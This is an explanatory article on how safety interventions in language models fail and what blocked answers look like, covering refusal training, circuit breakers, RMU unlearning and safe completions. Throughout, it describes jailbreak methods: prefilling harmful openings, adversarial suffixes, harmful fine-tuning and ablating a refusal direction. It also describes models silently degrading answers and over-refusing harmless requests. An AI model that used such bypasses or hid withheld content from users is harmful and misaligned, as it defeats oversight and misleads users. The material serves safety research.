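# Refusal or garbled output: how a language model's safety interventions should fail

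## What a blocked answer can look like

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies that offer these models to the public want them to withhold certain things, such as instructions for making a weapon. To do this, they can use safety interventions, which are changes to the model or the software around it that aim to prevent harmful output. They can train the model to decline, which changes its weights (the numbers it learned in training). They can also change its internal computation while it runs, lower the probability of particular words, or add a second program that cuts the answer off. When an intervention blocks a harmful answer, the user may instead see a polite refusal, a run of broken words, an error message, or a fluent but useless paragraph.

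### From prompt to answer

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a vector, a long list of numbers. The model itself is a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, treat the stack as a running sum: each layer reads the vector at every position, works out an update and adds it on. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

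h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward update works on one position alone. The vector h(ℓ) is the model's representation, or activation, at that layer and position.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the final representation into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With only three candidate tokens and logits of 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws a special end token.

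The probabilities always sum to one, so the model always produces some token. If an engineer lowers the top score in that example from 3 to −5, the runner-up's probability rises to 88%. Lowering the score doesn't make the model stop or produce an explanation. An intervention inside the model can only change which text comes out, so stopping the output requires either an early end token or a program outside the model that breaks the generation loop. Because the model generates one token at a time, an intervention can also take effect halfway through an answer, when the user has already read the first half.

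Interventions act at different points along this path. Refusal training and circuit breakers both change the weights before anyone uses the model. Circuit breakers train the model so that its representations are disrupted when it starts to produce harmful text. Activation steering alters the representations as the model runs, and logit suppression lowers the scores of some tokens. Detectors check the prompt, the representations or the output so far, and can stop generation.

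### Jailbreaks, and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input designed to get past these interventions. Some are stories or role-plays that people write by hand. Others come from programs that try many variants of a prompt and keep the ones that work. Where the interface allows it, an attacker can also write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue.

Jailbreaks are usually measured by attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, under a given attack, that a judge decides the model fulfilled. The judge is often another language model, and the rate can vary considerably depending on which one is used. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tested this by having four judge models score the same stored replies. On the attack where their scores differed most, the defence lowered the success rate under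 all four judges, but the absolute rates differed by a factor of two to four. The disagreement was over replies that contained the runnable skeleton of an attack program without the harmful part. Success rates are therefore less reliable for partial answers like these than for outright refusal or compliance.

The opposite error is over-refusal, which means blocking a harmless request. It is also harder to count when the blocked answer contains no explicit refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested for over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from real conversations. For ordinary models, they searched the replies for stock refusal phrases. For models with circuit breakers, they also used a perplexity score, which measures how improbable a text is as language, because a nonsense reply contains no such phrases.

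### Six output forms

Suppose, absurdly, that a developer has forbidden instructions for folding a paper boat, and a user asks for them. The replies below are invented.

| Output form | Reply | What the user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | "I can't help with folding paper boats." | The model is declining |
| System notice | "A safety filter stopped this response." | Software around the model stepped in |
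| Garbled output | "Take a sheet sheet of the }} boat fold ner ner ner" | Something went wrong, but not what |
| Dodge | "Paper boats have a long history, and they float best on still water." | The question went unanswered |
| Silent degradation | "Fold the paper a few times, then open it out into a boat shape." | Very little, without knowing how to fold one |
| Decoy answer | "Sure! Step 1: crease the sheet along its third diagonal." | Nothing, until the steps fail |

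An explicit refusal is a coherent statement by the model that it will not or cannot do what the user asked. Among current models, this is by far the most common form. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 replies. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%, and 77% of the replies did not deliver what the user had asked for. In 90% of those, the model said so directly. In the rest, the user had to infer it, sometimes from an expression of discomfort and sometimes only from the absence of what they had requested. The remaining 10% includes dodges, in which the model talks fluently about something else.

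In a further 2% of cases, the researchers received no message from the model, only an error showing that a safety filter had blocked the request. This is a system notice, a fixed message or status code from the software around the model. Consumer products also show system notices, such as OpenAI's "This content can't be shown". The scheme that Li and colleagues used has no category for garbled output (text with no usable meaning), so their figures don't measure how often it occurs.

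A survey of this kind also wouldn't easily catch silent degradation, where the intervention makes a fluent answer worse or less complete and the user isn't told. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses the term "partial compliance" for something similar, a reply that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and doesn't mention any limit. A coder who sees only the reply would probably score a well-made example as compliance by a rather weak model.

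Decoy answers are harmless replies made to look like harmful ones. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a defence built from several cooperating models, one of which is instructed to convince attackers that they are close to success, using professional-sounding language that gives them nothing useful. In *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025), a sample decoy agrees to the request and presents a string of emoji codes as the encoded instructions. That decoy is mostly meant to fool automated attacks, which keep rewriting a prompt until their own judge rates the result a success. A convincing fake ends the search early.

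### What sets an intervention off, and what the user then sees

An intervention's trigger is the condition that activates it, such as a suspicious phrase in the prompt or a pattern in the model's representations associated with harmful text. Its output form is what the user or the calling program then receives. Developers can change one without changing the other, though the two are easy to confuse because each method tends to pair a particular trigger with a particular output form.

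In June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 gave weakened answers to some requests without telling the user. Its system card, the document a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards, disclosed restrictions on requests for help in building frontier language models, with training pipelines and chip design as examples (quoted at length in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Fortune (2026) reported that requests touching on cybersecurity or biology were sent to a less powerful model with a visible notification, while requests for help in building frontier models got a less effective reply with no notification. Anthropic put the affected share at roughly 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it kept the restrictions but made them visible to the user. The critics whom Fortune described had objected to the concealment because they expected either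 to get what they asked for or to be told that they would not.

The same separation appears in an experiment by Zou and colleagues. They used one set of training examples to build both a circuit breaker and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's representations as the model writes. Both respond to signs of harmful content in the representations, but the circuit breaker disrupts the text, while the probe halts it and replaces it with a refusal message.

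It matters just as much whether an intervention works as designed or only in part. It may work only in part because an attack has weakened it or because it took effect late. The paper-boat model might then write "I can't help with that. Fold the sheet in half, then bring the corners down", which is a refusal followed by an answer. Li and colleagues judged each reply by what it delivered because models often announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. The model might also write "Fold the sheet in half, then bring the the corner ner ner", where the first step is real and the rest is noise. Zou and colleagues describe this pattern as common for circuit breakers under attack, with the model starting on the harmful content and lapsing into meaningless text before it gives the substance away. A method can therefore produce excellent output when it works fully and poor output when it works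 only in part, and a test that uses only plain, undisguised requests will mostly measure the former.

### The comparison with fail-stop machines

*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) bases a method for designing fault-tolerant computers on a processor that halts in response to any internal failure, before the effects become visible outside. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) lists three properties that make a processor fail-stop: it halts instead of passing on an erroneous result, any other processor can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives so that another machine can continue the work. A processor without these properties may do anything when it fails, including sending wrong results that other machines act on.

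*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) later separated two questions that "fail-stop" combines. The first is whether the service halts or becomes erratic, as in "babbling", and the second is whether the system signals the failure to its users.

The output forms map onto this fairly well. A system notice is closest to fail-stop behaviour because it halts and signals that it has. Garbled output is babbling, and its strangeness is the only signal. Silent degradation and decoys are unsignaled failures of content, which are worse than babbling because a downstream program or person may act on them. Over-refusal resembles what Avižienis and colleagues call a false alarm. They also define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are all minor, to an acceptable extent, which is different from fail-stop. Much of the case for garbled output depends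 on this difference, since a model that babbles instead of explaining how to make a weapon has failed safely but not detectably.

An explicit refusal is a poor example of a failure that halts the system and signals the problem, because it gives the signal without halting the model. The same model that might have written the harmful answer writes the refusal, and it can keep writing afterward.

A fail-stop processor halts because it is broken, whereas a model that blocks a request may be working exactly as its developers intended, even when its output is garbled. The two also differ in how failures are detected. Schneider approximated a fail-stop processor by running k + 1 copies of a program on separate machines and comparing what they tried to write to storage. Any disagreement revealed a fault, and the method worked as long as no more than k components failed. It relies on correct copies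 agreeing exactly and separate machines failing independently. There is no such exact standard for harmful text, so a detector has to estimate. Unlike a random fault, a jailbreak that defeats one copy of a model will probably defeat every identical copy, so adding copies gives little protection. A service that streams its answer token by token also cannot guarantee that it will halt before anything becomes visible, unless it holds the text back until a check is complete.

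### Three criteria

The comparison suggests judging an output form partly by how well it supports monitoring. The operator, and any program that calls the model, should be able to tell that an intervention fired, count how often this happens, and distinguish it from an ordinary malfunction. A status code makes this simple, but someone has to interpret a refusal written in prose. A good decoy misleads an operator reading the logs as readily as it misleads the attacker, unless the system separately records that it sent one.

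User trust concerns the person who asked, who is usually not an attacker. It covers whether they understand what happened, have a sensible next step, and can still rely on unblocked answers. Silent degradation undermines that reliance because, once users know it exists, any weak answer might be a deliberately degraded one.

Resistance to attack depends on how much harmful content an attacker can extract and how much the reply helps them plan their next attempt. The criteria conflict over the second part, because a clear refusal informs an attacker as well as it informs an honest user. Decoys are designed to address this problem. Experiments are needed to measure how much the information helps an attacker, who may have other ways of telling that an attempt has failed.

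## Refusal training: a clear refusal that can disappear entirely

Most explicit refusals come from refusal training, in which developers train a model on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. The trained model can refuse without extra software.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model a request and a reply to imitate. For the forbidden paper boat, the request might be "How do I fold a paper boat?" and the reply "I can't help with folding paper boats." The training program adjusts the weights to reduce

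loss = −Σ log p(token t | request, earlier tokens of the reply)

where the sum runs over every token in the reply. If the model gives the opening word "I" a probability of 10%, that word adds about 2.3 to the loss. At 90% it adds about 0.1. After many such examples, the model also refuses requests that were not among them.

Preference training uses the refusal as the preferred reply to the same request and adds a rejected reply, "Fold the sheet in half, then bring the corners down". Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own replies, and training favours those rated highly by a scoring model built from human judgments.

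The resulting refusals are easy to read because the developers trained the models on readable refusals. The refusals are also very uniform. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to two open models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma 7B model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

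What triggers a refusal is much harder to identify. The training examples show which requests to refuse but contain no rule, and the model may respond to a request's wording as much as to its substance.

### Why the first few words matter so much

Qi and colleagues argued that this kind of training often changes little beyond the opening of a reply. They tested versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B that had no safety training. When they started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", Llama-2's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, a refusal to give instructions is rarely followed by those instructions, so the models carried on refusing. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it has taught the model little more than to open with a refusal.

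They then compared the safety-trained models with the untrained ones, token by token, along the text of harmful answers. The two versions' probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. This matters because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(answer | request) = p(first token | request) × p(the rest | request, first token)

For illustration, suppose training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model will then give the harmful answer less than once in a thousand tries. But if an attacker supplies the first token, only the second factor applies, and the model completes the answer nine times in ten.

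Qi and colleagues traced the problem to a lack of training examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then becomes a refusal. People don't naturally write sample replies this way. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scoring model can rarely penalize what follows one.

Several kinds of attack take advantage of this. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1%, and with forty tokens it reached 57.0%. Sampling repeatedly with different randomness settings succeeded 54.9% of the time without a supplied opening. Six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the opening tokens.

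Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later open model from Meta. With refusal training alone, it complied with 12.4% of harmful requests without an attack and 84.9% when the attacker supplied the opening of the answer. Adding circuit breakers reduced the second figure to 3.3%. Hand-written jailbreaks succeeded only 8.3% of the time against refusal training alone, so a test that used only those would have made it look very strong.

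When refusal fails like this, the user gets a fluent answer that shows no sign of a safeguard. Partial failures happen too, but they were much rarer than full compliance in the survey by Li and colleagues. An operator who monitors the model by counting refusals would notice only that there were fewer.

### How many directions refusal needs

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a similar concentration inside the model. They averaged the representations of 128 harmful requests and of 128 harmless ones, at a given layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

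r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

They repeated this across layers and positions and kept the vector that best controlled refusal. To remove this refusal direction, they rescaled r to length one, written r̂, and took away each representation's component along it:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

If a representation had only two numbers, (3, 4), and r̂ were (0, 1), the result would be (3, 0).

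Removing one direction from each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, led them to answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Their other abilities barely changed. Llama-3-70B, for example, scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before. But scores dropped consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that includes conspiracy theories and stereotypes. Llama-3-70B's score fell from 61.8% to 59.5%. The removal didn't always work completely. The edited Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests, but with only 22.6% when it was given its default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines.

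Arditi and colleagues warned that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Later research partly supports that caution. *Minionese*, a 2026 study of safety across languages, treats two findings from 2025 as refinements of the single-direction result. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction and showed that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

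In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The style of the refusal varied with the direction, from citing a policy to asking for missing information.

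When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, which counts how many directions it takes to switch refusal both on and off. One direction was enough for safety refusals, and several different directions each worked about equally well. But even five were not enough for refusals that came from an instruction to decline every request. In one of the two models, removing several directions also began to make the text incoherent. Both models were small, with 3 and 8 billion weights, so the counts may not hold for the largest systems.

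The evidence on over-refusal is less settled. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that refusals of harmless requests spread across more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones, and suggested that removing only a few directions might not stop them. But Joad and colleagues saw over-refusal fall toward zero when they removed the safety direction alone.

So the 2024 result holds up as a claim about how to control refusal, at least in small open models, but not as a full description of how models represent it. The refusals developers most want to keep seem to be the ones that a single edit removes most cleanly. But the edit requires access to the model's weights or internal computation, which an ordinary user of a hosted model doesn't have.

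Auditors can use the same concentration. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the representations in 18 modified models aligned with the refusal direction of the official release each was based on. Their score, calibrated on other models, correlated strongly with how often the modified models avoided complying with harmful requests (r = 0.934). There were exceptions among the calibration models. One variant labelled "uncensored" still aligned positively with the direction but complied with 93.9% of harmful requests. That could happen if the direction partly tracks the recognition of harm, though Huang and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

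Repetitive openings may help explain why refusal is so concentrated. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, worked out that when the target of a training step is the first word of a refusal, part of the step always pushes the final representation toward the vector for that word. If nearly every refusal starts with "I", nearly all of these steps push toward the same vector.

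Labunets measured the spread with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors effectively occupies. For the target words themselves, it equals one divided by the share of the most common opening:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that start with the most common word)

It is therefore 1 if all refusals start the same way, and 16 if they use 16 openings equally often. Labunets found values of only about 1 to 3 in the model's representations of refused requests.

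To test whether variety helps, Labunets trained copies of a small model, OLMo-2 1B, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. Among copies that refused at about the same rate, removing the refusal direction reduced refusals less in those with more varied openings. The test covered one small model and an attacker who removes only one direction, and Labunets doubts that varied wording would be a complete defence. Varied wording would also make refusals harder to count by searching for stock phrases, although people would understand them just as easily.

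### Training a model to turn back

A more direct repair is to train on the missing examples. Qi and colleagues built 256 sets, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse straight after the request. The other half, they inserted 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary requests and replies, which helped to preserve the model's usefulness.

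The success rate of attacks that supply forty tokens of a harmful answer fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. With five tokens, it fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The improvement was smaller for adversarial suffixes (strings that a program optimizes to defeat refusal), whose success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests. Performance in ordinary use dropped slightly, with judges preferring the model's answers to those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Deliberate retraining on harmful data could still undo the safety training.

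The paper-boat model might now produce "Fold the sheet in half, then I can't help with folding paper boats." This is awkward but still an explicit refusal, and the reader can see where the model stopped. The output gives away part of the answer only if the model wrote the first half itself, rather than repeating words the attacker supplied.

Later studies tried other ways to extend refusal deeper into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed unsafe text at every position in a reply. Across three models, suppression between tokens 20 and 100 averaged 3.3 under ordinary DPO and 9.0 under staged training. The staged models also resisted supplied openings better.

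*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead took the hidden marker that normally opens the model's turn and inserted it partway through an answer. The model's representations at that marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones far more clearly than those at the last word it had written. The distinction grew sharper as the answer went on. A model that failed to refuse at the start may therefore still have the information it needs to stop.

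### Safe completions

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5, which it trained to give the most helpful reply that stays within its safety rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) introduces the method with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The first was worded like an engineering problem, and the second sounded slightly more suspicious. This difference in wording led o3, an earlier OpenAI model with ordinary refusal training, to answer the first in full and refuse the second in a single sentence.

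Safe-completion training begins with examples of three kinds of reply. The model answers harmless requests directly, gives only general information when the details would be risky, and declines with a reason and some alternatives when it can't safely help even in part. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply as

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. To take some invented numbers, a detailed harmful answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which earns nothing. A curt refusal scoring 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1, while a refusal that explains itself and suggests something useful might earn 0.6.

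Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and the other trained to give safe completions. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. In automated grading, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues judged the extra failures likely to be less severe.

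The unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. These models differ in much besides their safety training, but the matched pair showed a shift in the same direction. When a safe-completion model misjudges a request, it is more likely to provide a little of the harmful information than all of it.

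One drawback of this improvement is that the user may no longer be able to tell that the model withheld something. In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 opened with "Sorry—I can't help with detailed, actionable instructions" and then listed safer ways to proceed, so the user knows what is missing. But the training doesn't guarantee that the model will disclose what it left out. The scoring rewards transparent refusals as one form of helpfulness, but a reply can also score well by directly serving the user's request, so a general answer that never mentions the missing details could earn a high reward. The evaluations measured safety, helpfulness and the balance between them, but not whether partial answers disclosed their limits.

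Suppose a user asks for measurements and the model replies, "I can describe this in general terms, but I'll leave out the measurements." This is a partial answer with an explicit refusal. If the model gives the same general description without that sentence, the result is silent degradation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives. Some methods replace the refusal with safe content, but *ALTSTEER* is more cautious and keeps the refusal while trying to make the rest of the reply more constructive.

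### Consistency training and dodges

A model often refuses a plain request but answers the same request inside a jailbreak. Consistency training uses the refusal to teach the model to refuse the jailbreak version too. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of this method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, after collecting between 830 and 1,330 such cases for each model.

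The first version trains the model to answer the jailbreak with its own refusal of the plain request. The second trains the model so that its internal vectors for the jailbreak prompt resemble those for the plain request, over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. It does not train on the text of a reply.

| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success rate on harmful requests | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered |
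|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Consistency of text | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Consistency of representations | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 63.8% |

Training on text blocked far more attacks, but it also made the model refuse considerably more harmless requests. Those requests were designed to look like jailbreaks, so ordinary users would see a lower rate of wrongful refusals than the table shows. Irpan and colleagues also tested each method without the examples that developers normally add to discourage over-refusal.

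Irpan and colleagues also found that both versions sometimes refused directly and sometimes dodged the request, but the version trained on representations dodged more often. In one example, the user asked the model to play a boastful expert and explain how to obtain an ingredient for an illegal drug. The model trained on text dropped the role and refused. The model trained on representations stayed in character and promised to share some knowledge, but gave only warnings about the law and the health risks.

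Irpan and colleagues suggest that training a model to imitate specific words makes its replies more uniform than training it to match representations. This was their impression from reading the replies, and they gave no counts. It fits how refusal training generally works, since a developer who trains on the text of a refusal directly controls what the user sees. Training on representations can strengthen the same trigger while leaving the form of the output largely open.

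Most people could probably tell that the boastful expert had dodged, since the reply warned against the whole project. A program searching for phrases such as "I can't" would miss it. Model judges do better than phrase searches but are unreliable at recognizing refusals. When Irpan and colleagues reviewed replies chosen to be difficult, they agreed with their model judge 91% of the time on whether a reply was unsafe, but only 79% of the time on whether the model had refused a harmless request.

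A dodge gives the user a reason to suspect that something was withheld, because they didn't get what they asked for, but an undisclosed partial answer may not.

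## Circuit breakers: interrupting harmful text by breaking it

Circuit breakers constrain the wording of a blocked reply even less than consistency training on representations does. The training disrupts the model's representations of harmful text without specifying what the model should write instead, and the output is usually garbled.

Refusal training depends on the model recognizing a harmful request, which attackers can disguise in many ways. The answer they want stays much the same, so Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to act on the representations that form as the model processes a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it. They call their main version of the method Representation Rerouting.

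### Two sets of examples

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a model that had no safety restrictions. They removed any example that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test on.

The retain set contains text that the model should keep processing as before. For both Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it included ordinary conversations and examples from XSTest, a dataset about exaggerated refusal. Llama-3 already had refusal training, so its retain set also included refusals of harmful requests.

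### The two losses

During training, the original model and a copy of it both read each example. Only the copy changes. For a harmful example, the training program compares their representations at layers 10 and 20 and calculates

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(original, new))

where the cosine is

cos(original, new) = (original · new) / (|original| × |new|)

and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero.

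Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and the original model's is (3, 4). If the copy's is also (3, 4), the dot product is 25, both lengths are 5, and the loss is 25/25 = 1. If training moves the copy's representation to (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the loss is 0. Moving it further, to (−3, −4), would give a cosine of −1, but ReLU turns that into 0. Once the vector is at a right angle to the original, moving it further away doesn't lower the loss.

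For text in the retain set, the program measures how far the representation has drifted:

retain loss = |new − original|

A harmless representation that stays at (3, 4) incurs no penalty, but moving it to (4, −3) would incur a penalty of √50, or about 7.1. The same move that satisfies the rerouting loss on harmful text is therefore heavily penalized on harmless text.

The program adds the two losses together using weights that change as training proceeds:

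total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and α sets the overall strength. For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150. The rerouting weight therefore falls from 10 to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end, while the retain weight rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Starting the retain weight at zero does little harm because the copy is still identical to the original. Training focuses first on breaking the harmful representations, then increasingly on protecting everything else.

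The whole process took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. It changed only small matrices added to the model's layers up to layer 20, and left the original weights unchanged.

### Why the text breaks

The rerouting loss only specifies where a representation should not point, so many new representations satisfy it equally well. In two dimensions, (4, −3), (−4, 3) and (40, −30) are all at right angles to (3, 4). Llama-3-8B's representations have 4,096 numbers each, which leaves 4,095 independent directions at right angles to the original.

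To see how this affects the text, suppose a model with a toy vocabulary is about to write the next word of the paper-boat instructions. It scores each token by taking the dot product of its final representation with that token's vector.

| Token | Token's vector | Score at (3, 4) | Score at (4, −3) | Score at (−4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fold | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| ner | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
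| }} | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | −5 | 5 |

In the original model, "fold" is the most likely next token by a wide margin. After rerouting, the most likely token is "ner" or "}}". No one chose these tokens, and which one comes out on top depends on which perpendicular direction training happened to find.

In the real model, a dozen more layers process the altered vector before it becomes scores. Those layers learned to work with the representations of ordinary text, and the rerouting loss never trains them to produce any particular words from the altered ones. Zou and colleagues also noticed that the altered vectors often became much longer, although neither loss requires this on harmful text. The model still has to produce a token at every step, so it writes a poor one and then continues from text that includes it.

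The loss allows a meaningful reply such as a refusal, because a representation that led to one would also score zero if it were at a right angle to the original. Zou and colleagues describe their aim as moving harmful states toward either incoherence or refusal, but the training does not favor refusal.

### RMU and the loss of the prompt

Circuit breakers developed from Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. RMU also keeps harmless representations in place, but it sends every harmful one to the same fixed point:

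loss = |h_new(harmful text) − c·u|² + α |h_new(harmless text) − h_original(harmless text)|²

Here h is the representation at a chosen layer, u is a random direction picked before training, and c sets the length of the target. If u were (0.8, 0.6) and c were 6.5, training would push the representation of every forbidden text toward (5.2, 3.9), whether the text was about viruses or malware.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out why this produces nonsense. They assumed that training succeeds, so that each harmful token's representation becomes c·u plus a small random error ε. The remaining layers, written g, and the final matrix W then turn it into logits. For a small error, this is approximately

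logits ≈ W g(c·u) + (a matrix that depends on c·u) × ε

The first term is the same for every forbidden prompt. Only the error varies, and under their assumption it carries no information about the question or what the model has written so far, so the model chooses each word almost independently of the words around it.

To test this, Dang and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions before and after RMU. They recorded the highest logit at each of the first 30 tokens. After RMU, these logits were generally lower and closer together, which Dang and colleagues interpret as lower confidence. This is indirect evidence, because softmax depends on the gaps between logits, so lowering every logit by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged.

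The accuracy results are easier to interpret. On four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%, the model's score fell from 63.7% to 28.8% in biology and from 43.5% to 28.8% in cybersecurity. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

RMU depends on choosing the right target length for harmful representations. In Zephyr's early layers, these representations were shorter than the target of 6.5, and training stretched them to that length. In the middle and later layers, they were already longer than the target, and training barely changed them. RMU worked well from layer 3 to layer 10 and poorly after that. Dang and colleagues fixed this by scaling the target to the length of each original representation.

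The same problem may explain why Zou and colleagues could not get RMU's loss to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral, RMU reduced the average attack success rate to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for Representation Rerouting. But the RMU model scored lower on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality from 1 to 10, with 7.1 against 7.5. The rerouting loss uses only the angle between two vectors, so it doesn't require a target length.

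### Refusal first, garble second

A model with circuit breakers can still refuse in plain English. If someone simply asks Llama-3 for something harmful, it will usually refuse much as it did before, because the retain set included refusals and training preserved their representations. The circuit breaker matters mostly when an attack has got past the refusal.

Llama-3 tends to refuse harmful requests, so pairing a harmful request with a harmful answer in the training data poorly reproduces what happens inside the model during a successful jailbreak. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples that kept the harmful answer but removed the request. This lowered the average success rate across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

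Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the refusals out of the retain set. Average attack success fell further, from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the model became less capable. Without those examples, rerouting can also disrupt the model's habit of refusing. On this evidence, preserving readable refusals raises average attack success by about two percentage points, and they kept the refusals in the retain set.

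The timing of the circuit breaker affects how much the user reads. Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3 and Mistral the opening of an answer about making an illegal drug, and both models' representations changed sharply while they were still reading it. When hyphens separated the letters of the drug's name, Mistral's representations changed mainly after it had started writing. This later break produces the half-real, half-garbled answers described earlier.

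### How well it blocks attacks

Zou and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without circuit breakers on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which were used in the training. A language model judged whether each reply fulfilled the harmful request, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal training only | With circuit breakers |
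|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled, average of ten conditions | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Optimized suffix added to the prompt | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker alters the model's representations | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Harmful function calls, plain request | 58% | 8% |
| Harmful function calls, forced | 82% | 14% |
| Harmless WildChat requests blocked | 2.2% | 6.2% |

Mistral was much more vulnerable at first, and its average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded against it 23.3% of the time. Both models kept nearly all of their general ability. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench went from 8.05 to 8.00. A second Mistral model, trained against one specific attack, scored 6.00, compared with 7.60 for the original.

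These success rates don't distinguish refusal from garble, because a judge scoring whether the model fulfilled the request gives "I can't help with that" and "ner ner ner" the same score. The drop from 38.1% to 3.8% is good evidence that harmful answers became rarer, but it doesn't show how often the user could tell why the request failed.

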